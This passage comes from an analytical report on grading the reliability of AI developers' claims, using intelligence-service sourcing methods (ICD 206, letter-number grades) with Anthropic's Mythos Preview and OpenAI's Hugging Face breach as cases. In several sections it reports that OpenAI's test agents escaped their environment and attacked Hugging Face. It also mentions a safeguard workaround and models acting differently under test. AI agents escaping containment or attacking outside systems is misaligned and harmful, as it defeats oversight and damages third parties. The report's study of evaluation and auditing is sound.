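The likely reason is that each question draws attention to a different grade. The number concerns whether the information is true, so it has more influence when the question is about accuracy. People usually apply the word "trustworthy" to the speaker, so it makes them focus on the letter grade.

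The effect on trustworthiness is better established than the effect on accuracy. The analysts favored the better source in all three pairs of grades the researchers compared, and the public did so in two. The effect on accuracy was small and appeared only among the analysts, for E1 against A5. Even so, a manager who asks "Do you trust this?" may get a different ranking from one who asks "Is this true?", and the second question is usually the one that matters for a decision. Accuracy ratings were also the only ratings in the study that predicted, for every grade the researchers checked, whether people said they would use the information.

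In the 2025 experiment, the letter and the number had about equal influence on judgments other than trustworthiness, but for Samet's captains the number had twice the influence of the letter. This may be because the label for 1 had changed from "confirmed by other sources", which is good evidence even when the source is poor, to "completely credible". That can't be the whole explanation, because the captains gave the number about twice the weight of the letter even among grades with numbers from 2 to 5.

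Kelly and colleagues suggest that a report's content might affect how people weigh its two grades. Samet's captains had at least a one-sentence report about an attack and estimated the chance of an event, whereas the 2025 participants had only a code and rated the quality of unspecified information. People who see only a code may simply give its two grades equal weight. Analysts nearly always have a message to read, and its details might affect their judgment more than either grade, so they may not weigh the grades as the 2025 participants did.

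The analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers. Only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales, so the study did not compare experts in the code with beginners, and the similar answers may not mean that training makes little difference to how people read it.

### Comparing grades with the truth

These experiments are about how people assign and read grades, not whether reports with better grades are more often true. The captains gave a B2 report an average probability of 81%, which is accurate only if about 81% of B2 reports turn out to be true. Samet proposed this kind of check for the single probability scale, where the percentage of reports that prove true should match the probability they were given.

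The check would be fairly easy for B2. If a service followed up 100 unrelated B2 reports and found that 81 were true, it could estimate the real rate to within about 8 points. Rarer grades would be much harder to check. If grades were distributed as in the 1968 exercise, 1,000 reports would include 740 B2s but only 130 with mismatched grades, spread over 30 possible combinations. That averages about four reports per combination, far too few to show whether E1 reports are true more often than A5 reports.

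An AI assessor could build up such a record faster than most intelligence services, because outsiders can test many of a company's claims about a model once it is released. The assessor would write down a grade and a probability for each claim before it was tested, then count how many claims at each grade and probability proved true. Having two people grade the claims independently would help, because any disagreement would show up before anyone knew which claims were true. Claims about security breaches or training data would take longer to settle, and some might never be, so a good record on testable claims would be weaker evidence of how well the assessor grades these.

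## Grading what AI developers say about their own systems

A developer claim is a statement by an AI company about the capability, safety or security of its own systems. An assessor can grade these claims much as an intelligence service grades an informant's report, by asking what the company is in a position to know, how competent it is to judge, how its earlier claims turned out and what it gains if people believe it. Unlike most informants, a company also decides how much others can check its claims.

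Access is a developer's main strength as a source. Its staff can run an unreleased model, read the training logs and switch off the safeguards. But they can still miss what their own systems are doing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. If it had honestly denied involvement on July 17, it would have been wrong. The failure was in OpenAI's monitoring, so it is a reason to doubt the company's statements about security but not its benchmark scores.

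An AI developer can gain by overstating what its models can do if it wants investors or customers, or by understating the danger if it fears regulation. Anthropic had reason to do both within ten weeks. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave access only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's own account of its tests, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), called the model a "watershed moment for security". In June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a way around Fable's safeguards. According to SC Media, Anthropic replied that other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the abilities this workaround would unlock. Both statements could be true, because the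 workaround may have unlocked only a small part of what the models can do, but Anthropic's emphasis shifted from how far ahead its model was to how ordinary the exposed abilities were.

When a company controls access to its AI system, outsiders are less able to test what it says about that system. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was effectively deciding who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever developed. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a skeptic who thought Anthropic's announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model.

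Companies also choose which results to publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* covers an accusation that OpenAI suppressed research. OpenAI denies this and says it has expanded its economic research. Outsiders can't settle the dispute by reading the published papers, because accurate papers can still give a false impression if the company held back unfavorable ones.

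### Five types of claim

A company needs a separate reliability grade for each type of claim, because its motive to mislead and its chance of being caught vary from one type to another. Otherwise, accurate benchmark scores would raise the grade given to its promises about safeguards.

Benchmark scores are the easiest claims to check once a model is public, which discourages companies from inventing them. The usual problem is how the company produced the score. According to the appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI reports whether a model passes each of its simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the average success rate of single attempts on its hacking challenges. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would have an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of succeeding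 at least once in 16. Both figures would be accurate, so a grader should note the method beside the grade.

Dangerous-capability results are more convincing when they show that a model can do something than when they show that it can't. A failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model kept improving as testers let it process more text, up to their limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments). A company that stopped at a tenth of that could honestly have reported a weaker model. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore deserves a worse number unless the company shows how hard it tried to find that ability.

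Claims about safeguards are difficult to confirm because the next attack might succeed no matter how many have failed, and a single success can disprove the claim. Their wording also matters. Anthropic called the workaround for Fable "narrow" and said that no universal one was available. The second statement means that no single method defeats all the safeguards, which could be true even if many methods each defeat some of them.

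A company has the strongest reasons to say little about security incidents, and outsiders can seldom see its logs. Its account is much easier to check when the victim has logs of its own. Hugging Face's report on the July breach included code and evidence from its systems, and Forlini found it notably more technical than OpenAI's. Because Hugging Face could contradict OpenAI's account of the attack, that account is easier to trust than one of a breach confined to OpenAI's own servers would be.

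A company can build a track record from its forecasts only if someone can later tell whether they came true. Carlini and colleagues expect that, in the long term, models like Mythos Preview will help defenders more than attackers. They give no date or measure, so it is hard to say what would show the forecast to be wrong.

### Admissions against interest

An admission against interest, a statement that harms whoever makes it, can deserve extra weight because a source has little reason to make it if it is false. Suppose a company that missed warning signs before a breach would admit it 30% of the time, and a company that missed none would falsely admit it 1% of the time. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 30. If every company that doesn't admit it denies it, a denial has a ratio of 70 to 99, or about 0.7, which is hardly any evidence.

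OpenAI made such an admission in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face breach, conceding that it could have responded earlier to some of the signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several occasions when OpenAI failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The admission is believable, but OpenAI wasn't free to stay silent about the breach, because Hugging Face had published its own report four weeks earlier and outside investigators published theirs on the same day as OpenAI.

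An admission is also evidence only of what the company admits. It doesn't show that the company has listed every failure, and Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

Some apparent admissions serve the company's interest. "Our model is dangerously good at hacking" also advertises the model. Anthropic's April account contains better examples of admissions against interest, though they are minor. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview couldn't turn one flaw it had found into a working attack, and that another flaw would probably be hard for anyone to use. These details slightly weaken the company's case, so they are probably true. Still, a company might include a few small concessions to make its larger claims more persuasive.

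### Grading the Mythos Preview claims

Anthropic's April announcement contained several claims that need separate grades. Carlini and colleagues claimed that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models both at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and at writing exploits (working methods of using those flaws). They also claimed that it could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

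As evidence that Mythos Preview could write exploits, Anthropic reported that it produced 181 working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, while the earlier model Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. But software makers had so far fixed less than 1% of these flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some of its claims "difficult to verify".

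A grade of C seems right for the source. The researchers had full access to the model, published under their own names and described their methods. They also reported that Firefox's developers had confirmed all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 found, which is some evidence of a good record. But that record comes from Anthropic's own account, and the company stood to gain from a dramatic announcement.

The claims about finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits each get a 3. Models had been improving at hacking, which fits both claims, but nothing outside the company confirmed such a large jump. The claim about every major system gets a 6 because outsiders couldn't see most of the evidence. Samet's captains gave a C3 an average probability of 60%, which can serve as a starting point for the two claims graded 3.

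Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), compared with about 3 months for GPT-5.5. A review might find a result like this 80% of the time if the jump in exploit writing were real, and perhaps 10% of the time if it weren't. That likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds that the jump is real from 3:2 to 12:1, a probability of 92%.

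The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was ambiguous. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations might have been searching harder. This evidence therefore gets a ratio of only 1.5.

On the other side, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched. The startup AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Together, these two findings get a ratio of 0.5. The odds fall from 3:2 to about 1.1:1, or 53%. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws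 were serious.

The experts' letter followed a few days later. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the group, which wanted the government to lift its restrictions. SC Media counted 126 signatories. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and argued that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and a Chinese open-source model had abilities similar to those the workaround exposed.

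The signatories had relevant expertise but also a motive to make the models sound ordinary. SC Media reported one critic's complaint that some signatories had previously described Mythos as a threat. If the signatories would have written much the same letter 60% of the time when Anthropic's claims were true and 80% of the time when the claims were false, the letter's likelihood ratio is 0.75 for each claim.

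| Claim about Mythos Preview | Anthropic's word alone | After Epoch AI's review | After the experts' letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far better than earlier models at writing exploits | C3, 60% | C1, 92% | C1, 90% |
| Far better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities | C3, 60% | C3, 53% | C3, 46% |
| Can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser | C6 | C6 | C6 |

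The reliability grade stays at C throughout because one confirmed claim is too short a record to justify a B. All the ratios are guesses, and another grader could reasonably choose different ones. For example, the experts' letter compared Mythos with other models available in June, which might have caught up since April. A grader who thinks they did could ignore the letter.

The choice of source grade matters less when the later evidence is strong. Samet's captains put B3 at 67% and D3 at 48%. For writing exploits, a grader who started from B3 would end at 92%, and one who started from D3 would end at 85%. For finding vulnerabilities, where the evidence is mixed, they would end further apart, at 53% and 34%.

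The 1 for exploit writing is also open to dispute, because it requires independent confirmation. One of the benchmarks behind much of the jump in Epoch AI's index was Anthropic's own, and Anthropic reported the score. The strongest independent evidence came from AISI, which built and ran its own tests. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. A stricter grader might still give a 2, because AISI's tests required several skills besides exploit writing. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

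Graders also need to know which version of a model the evidence concerns. AISI reported that Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, but Epoch AI reports that the version Anthropic gave its partners completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's first results therefore probably came from an earlier version. Epoch AI found that earlier version very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so some of the skeptics were right about the version whose results they had seen.

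The podcast host Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the question. That is close to Epoch AI's result for finding vulnerabilities but far from its result for writing exploits, so a single probability for the whole announcement would leave out most of what Epoch AI learned.

### What outside evaluation can add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which means measuring or analyzing the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it. An outside assessment can involve either or both. AISI evaluated Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Its tests made Anthropic's general claim about that ability much more likely to be true, but they did not verify the company's figure of 181 Firefox exploits, which still rests on Anthropic's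 word.

An audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, combines verification of a company's claims with evaluation against relevant standards, and the auditors get secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit could have missed:

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some non-public information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
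| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, internal documents and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favorable results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
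| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed more research. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year. Some of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, but this doesn't make the scheme less useful to a grader.

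The levels are most useful for judging reassuring findings. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, after three weeks of testing, that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, that finding is decent evidence against an obvious danger but almost none against a hidden one. An assessor who treats it as independent confirmation that the model is safe would be rating the company's claim a 1 largely on the company's own word.

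Most evaluators get less access than that. Brundage and colleagues found that most could only use a model as an ordinary customer would. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts and depended on the developer's goodwill to keep that access. Developers could also influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers of a favorable evaluation therefore often can't tell whether the contract would have let the evaluator publish an unfavorable one.

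Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to better terms with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. They let it test internal models and review non-public evidence for a report on the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control. In a later progress report, METR (2026) said this deeper access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Readers still can't see all of the evidence, but they know that the companies decided what to withhold.

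Even a short investigation can correct what the public believes if the investigators see the right records. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine what its agents had done. In six days of work at OpenAI's premises, they found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

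The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI traced the events before the breach back to May. Readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account for the earlier weeks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but OpenAI engaged those advisers itself.

### The OpenAI dismissals

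Evaluators also depend on what a company's staff tell them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, and includes the two sides' conflicting accounts of the reason.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before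 sharing them.

Both sides know far more than any outsider and have strong motives. Their accounts could be partly compatible, because an employee might break a disclosure rule while giving an evaluator something useful. Without seeing the policies and messages, an outsider has little basis for preferring either explanation.

The dispute may weaken evaluations whichever side is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious hidden problem, and that staff who knew of one would mention it 70% of the time. If nobody mentions a problem, the chance falls to 23%. If frightened staff would mention it only 30% of the time, the same silence lowers the chance only to 41%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues,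 2025) recommended both whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation, and this example shows why an evaluator might need both.

### The missing record

Nobody appears to publish a running record of which developer claims about capabilities, safeguards and incidents later proved true, so graders have little basis for giving a company a letter grade for reliability. Reviews like Epoch AI's assess individual claims, but people tend to review the claims that attract attention, and these may not be typical.

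Some corrections also never become public. Brundage and colleagues report that UK and US government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is good for safety, but a company that corrects a false private claim before release leaves the same public record as one that was right from the start.

Anthropic made part of its record easier to check. For some of the vulnerabilities it couldn't describe in April, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document about the vulnerability. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that Anthropic had written the document by April, but not that the vulnerability was real or serious. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected software maker. For a flaw reported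 on April 7, the deadline was August 20, so a grader can now check whether Anthropic met it and whether the document supports the original claim.

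## Describing sources so that readers can judge them

A reader can't tell from a grade of C for Anthropic what doubts the grader had about the company. US intelligence analysts explain such doubts in words, under rules that ODNI sets out in ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The current version dates from January 22, 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and replaced one from 2007.

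### What ICD 206 requires

The directive covers finished products that an agency sends outside the agency and that rest mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. Each agency nominates the types of product the rules apply to. The rules don't cover working drafts. Pangea Research, in *Show Your Work*, compares the difference between drafts and finished products to that between a private firm's internal memo and the report it delivers to a client.

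Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they name a source in the text, and whenever a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a level of confidence depends on one. The endnote gives the source's originator, title and date, and enough detail for a reader with the right clearance to find it. Analysts should cite the most original usable source, so an analyst who read about a government report in a newspaper should cite the report itself. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not merely to show how much they read.

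Each cited source also needs a source descriptor, either in the main text, which ODNI prefers, or in the endnote. For a report from an informant or a diplomat, the analyst takes the descriptor from the original report and must explain any substantial change. Analysts may write their own descriptors for public sources, and people who assess AI nearly always have to write their own.

In a crisis, an agency can send out a product without full sourcing, but it must reissue the product with the sourcing within 30 days. It can also request an exemption for a type of product if mission-critical circumstances would consistently prevent compliance. The agency has to keep a record, usually for at least a year, of any source that might disappear, such as a web page or a phone call.

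The exception that matters most for AI is that agencies remove sourcing information from any product they intend to release to the public. Published intelligence estimates therefore lack source descriptors, so the version that readers with security clearances see is a better model for a public AI report.

### Public sources and AI tools

On December 2, 2024, ODNI issued a supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, on citing publicly available information, commercially available information and intelligence derived from them. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research says the distinction between public and commercial information matters because a reader can look up a court filing but may have to buy access to a commercial database. If the provider isn't the original source, the citation should state who created the data, where it is hosted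 and any changes made to it. An AI assessor who takes a benchmark score from a public leaderboard should likewise say whether the leaderboard's staff ran the test or copied the developer's figure.

The 2024 standard also requires analysts to cite AI tools as sources. For a generative model, they must record details such as the version and the prompt, because changing either can change the answer. For a system that identifies objects in photographs, readers need to know its training data, its accuracy and the minimum confidence score at which the analyst accepted a match. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen says the guidance lets agencies cite an AI system's judgments or scores along with how they were determined.

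Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces two of the standard's sample descriptors. The first describes a platform hosted by a think tank, including its mission of increasing public spending on a subject, and adds that its guest authors do original, factual research but often from a particular policy position. This is a good descriptor because it shows readers why to take the research seriously and which way it might lean. The second, for a generative AI tool, names the platform and repeats the prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader could try the same prompt but would not learn from the descriptor how often the tool makes things up. An analyst ought to add whether anyone checked the citations.

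People who assess AI have a particular reason to describe their sources, because they sometimes use one model to grade another's answers. If a report gives the share of harmful answers as 4%, readers need to know whether people or a model judged the answers and, if a model did, how often its judgments matched people's.

### What a descriptor should cover

ICD 203 and ICD 206 list the same factors. The questions beside them here adapt each one to an AI evaluation.

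| Factor | Question about an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and completeness | Have the testers' earlier results held up, and did they report every test they ran? |
| Possible denial and deception | Could the developer have hidden something, or could the model have behaved differently because it recognized a test? |
| Age and continued currency | Has the developer changed the model or its safeguards since? |
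| Technical elements of collection | How many attempts did the model get, and with what tools? |
| Access | Did the testers use the model as customers do, or could they switch off safeguards and read internal records? |
| Validation | Has anyone else obtained the same result? |
| Motivation | What does the source gain if readers believe the result? |
| Possible bias | Do the testers have beliefs or working relationships that might affect what they look for? |
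| Expertise | Do the testers know the field in which they are judging the model? |

ODNI says a descriptor "can include" these nine factors, so the analyst doesn't have to cover them all for every source and picks the ones that bear on the judgment. For the truck driver who reported blast walls and explosives, those would be the driver's access to the yard and ignorance of chemistry, neither of which a reader could learn from a reliability rating of B.

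### One claim, described three ways

Suppose an AI risk report contains this sentence about an imaginary model:

> Model X cannot break into a company's network without human help.

With no source, readers can only trust the report's authors. A bare citation at least tells them where to look:

> Model X cannot break into a company's network without human help, according to Northgate's evaluation of March 2026.

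With a full descriptor, the sentence grows to three:

> In March 2026 Northgate, a private evaluator, reported that Model X failed in all 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network without human help. Northgate spent five days testing a version from three weeks before release, through the interface that customers use and with the safeguards on. The developer paid for the tests and could have blocked publication.

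Writing the descriptor has changed the claim from "cannot" to "failed in all 20 attempts". The new claim is weaker, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. The model may also have refused to attack because of its safeguards, in which case it might succeed for someone who got around them. Northgate may also have tested a different version from the one on sale.

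If Northgate's evaluation was the only one, the developer's power to block an unfavorable report doesn't by itself weaken a favorable one, since the developer would have allowed that anyway. For example, a reader might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has this ability. If an evaluator would miss the ability 20% of the time when it exists, and would always report that the model failed when it doesn't, Northgate's report raises the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50% to 83%.

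But the developer might have hired three evaluators and allowed only one favorable report to appear. If the model has the ability and the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated, at least one of the three would miss it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The same report now raises the probability to only 67%. So the descriptor still needs to include whether the developer commissioned other tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, includes this question and asks about unreported tests on earlier versions, limits on publication and how the evaluators dealt with the risk that unwelcome results go unpublished.

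### Describing all the sources together

According to ODNI, analysts should use a source summary statement to assess their sources together, identify the most important ones, explain where sources meaningfully support or contradict one another, and mention any special expertise the analysts drew on. The statement can show readers what even excellent descriptors of individual sources may not, such as that the main conclusion depends on only one of fifteen sources. It becomes more important as a product gets more complex or cites more sources.

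The left-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is a statement of about 120 words for an imaginary chapter on AI misuse.

| Source summary statement | Why the sentence is there |
|---|---|
| This chapter cites 34 sources, of which 25 are documents that four AI companies published about their own models. | Readers learn at once that most of the evidence is companies' testimony about themselves. |
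| The companies could test their models fully, but they chose what to publish and gain if readers think the models are safe. | It gives the main strength of these sources, access, and their main weaknesses, selection and motive. |
| The main conclusion, that safeguards stop most misuse by beginners, depends on two company reports and one government test. | Anyone who wants to check the conclusion can read three documents instead of 34. |
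| The government test supports the company reports, but it covered only one model, which the developer has since replaced. | Readers might otherwise assume that the government had confirmed the results for all four companies. |
| Two university studies found weaker safeguards, though on older models. | It discloses the conflicting evidence, along with a reason the conflict may be out of date. |
| No source covers models that the companies use only internally, so the conclusion doesn't extend to them. | It marks where the evidence stops. |
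| A former safeguards tester at one of the companies advised the authors. | It discloses useful expertise and a possible bias. |

The sentence about internal models goes beyond what ICD 206 lists for these statements, but ICD 203 tells analysts to address critical gaps. That sentence may be the most useful of the seven, because a list of sources doesn't show readers what none of the sources covered.

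### What AI risk reports disclose

Three reports from 2026 show how far current practice is from this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on guidance from over 100 experts, numbers its references and marks "industry-affiliated" ones with an asterisk. A reference counts as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors.

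The asterisk warns readers about motive and takes up almost no space, but it doesn't distinguish between sources that need very different descriptors. OpenAI's account of its own GPT-5 gets one, and so does a well-known Google paper on image recognition whose method other researchers have used for years. The marking also looks inconsistent. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google.

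Bengio and colleagues come close to a source summary statement in their introduction. They say the evidence is robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but depends on modeling, laboratory studies and theory for others. They also list the companies that reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and state that the writing team had full discretion over the content. However, the introduction doesn't connect particular conclusions to the sources they depend on.

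The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also has numbered references, but its text says little about some of the sources. Its executive summary attributes a finding about how fast AI agents are improving to "one study", without naming it. Its first chapter reports that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, and gives a reference number, but doesn't say who counted the conversations or which chatbots people were using. If a company counted its own users' conversations, it had excellent access to the data, but the figure might not apply to other companies' chatbots.

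The panel describes itself more carefully. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and they broadly agree with the findings without each endorsing every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) still objected that the report leaves open how the panel's independence is secured and demonstrated. The opening list of members gives their countries but not their employers, which would be more useful for judging independence.

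METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the study of AI agents inside four companies, discloses the most of the three. METR lists the access it got, which included the models' raw reasoning, and says that any company could have withdrawn without public notice before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

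METR also describes its own motives. It admits that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back when they wanted something removed. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. On a separate page, METR explains that it accepts no payment for this work but does receive access and free use of models. ICD 206 doesn't require such disclosures, because its descriptors describe sources rather than analysts, but they are a sensible addition for an evaluator that will need the companies' cooperation again.

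An outside review can also supply the descriptor that a company's document lacks. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) saw additional non-public material and judged, in its original review, that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anyone who cites the Anthropic report for that claim without mentioning the review leaves out information that readers need to judge the source.

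### The costs of describing sources

Descriptors make reports longer. The full version of the Northgate claim is 60 words, compared with 18 for the bare citation. Describing 100 sources this way would add about 4,200 words to a chapter, and few people would read them. If the key judgments depend on ten of those sources, describing only the ten adds 420 words, which seems reasonable. A short label is enough for routine sources. METR marks each evaluation on its website either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", and readers can learn a good deal even from that.

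Source descriptions also take time to write, and AI companies often produce their reports in a hurry before a release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, argues that a common list of requirements saves effort because writers no longer have to work out what is essential.

A more serious problem is that a descriptor can expose a source who needs to stay anonymous. Suppose 40 people at a company saw a test result. "An employee who saw the result" could be any of them, but "a researcher who saw the result and left in October" might be only one. The writer can usually keep the part about access, which affects how far to believe the source, and drop the job and the date. Sometimes, though, the revealing detail is also important to readers, such as a recent dismissal that gives the source a grudge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests giving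 hazardous technical details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and printing that party's statement. The same approach could work here. Readers would have to trust the third party, but they would no longer depend on the writer alone. Most sources in AI assessment are published documents, so this problem mainly concerns leaks and interviews.

Descriptors can also become stock phrases. "Company documents may reflect commercial interests" is true of every company document, so it doesn't help a reader decide between two of them. ODNI warns analysts against boilerplate when they explain how a judgment has changed, and the same warning applies here. Writers can test a descriptor by applying it to a different source. If it still fits, it needs a fact specific to the original source, such as the number of attempts or the name of whoever paid. Standard forms can help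 if they have fields for facts like these. If a form just has a box marked "reliability", writers will mostly enter "generally reliable", which is as unclear as "fairly reliable", a phrase whose meaning Samet's captains couldn't agree on.

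## Checking whether several reports are really one

Circular reporting happens when one original report reaches an analyst by several routes and the analyst mistakes the repetition for independent confirmation. Source descriptors don't always prevent this, because an analyst can describe each of three sources accurately without noticing that two of them heard the story from the third.

Sometimes the reports share an origin. Suppose the foreman who told the truck driver about explosives also told a customs clerk, and the driver and the clerk report to different case officers. The service then has two informants who have never met, but still only the foreman's word. *From Unreliable Sources* defines independence as no information passing between sources. The driver and the clerk seem to meet that definition until someone traces both their reports back to the foreman.

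The same problem can arise inside a service. If an analyst mentions the explosives in a paper without naming a source, a colleague may cite the paper as a second source. ICD 206's rule about citing the most original usable source helps prevent this.

A report can also return through a foreign partner. The service shares the foreman's story with an ally, and the ally includes it in an assessment without saying where it came from. When the service receives the assessment, the ally appears to have its own informant. This kind of duplication is the hardest to catch, because allies hide their sources from each other.

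### Curveball and the Niger documents

Official inquiries found problems like these in the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his story to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but gave the Americans almost no direct access to him. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agency had circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons relied mainly on him for its judgment about the laboratories. The CIA concluded in 2004 that he had made the story up.

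A few other sources seemed to confirm it. In a February 2003 speech to the United Nations, US Secretary of State Colin Powell cited four human sources on mobile laboratories. One of them was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled a fabricator, but the agency had not withdrawn the defector's original report.

The four sources' agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked. UN inspectors had suspected since the 1990s that Iraq might use mobile laboratories, so an informant could have described one without seeing it. Agreement is more convincing when the shared detail was unlikely beforehand, such as the same seven-digit code.

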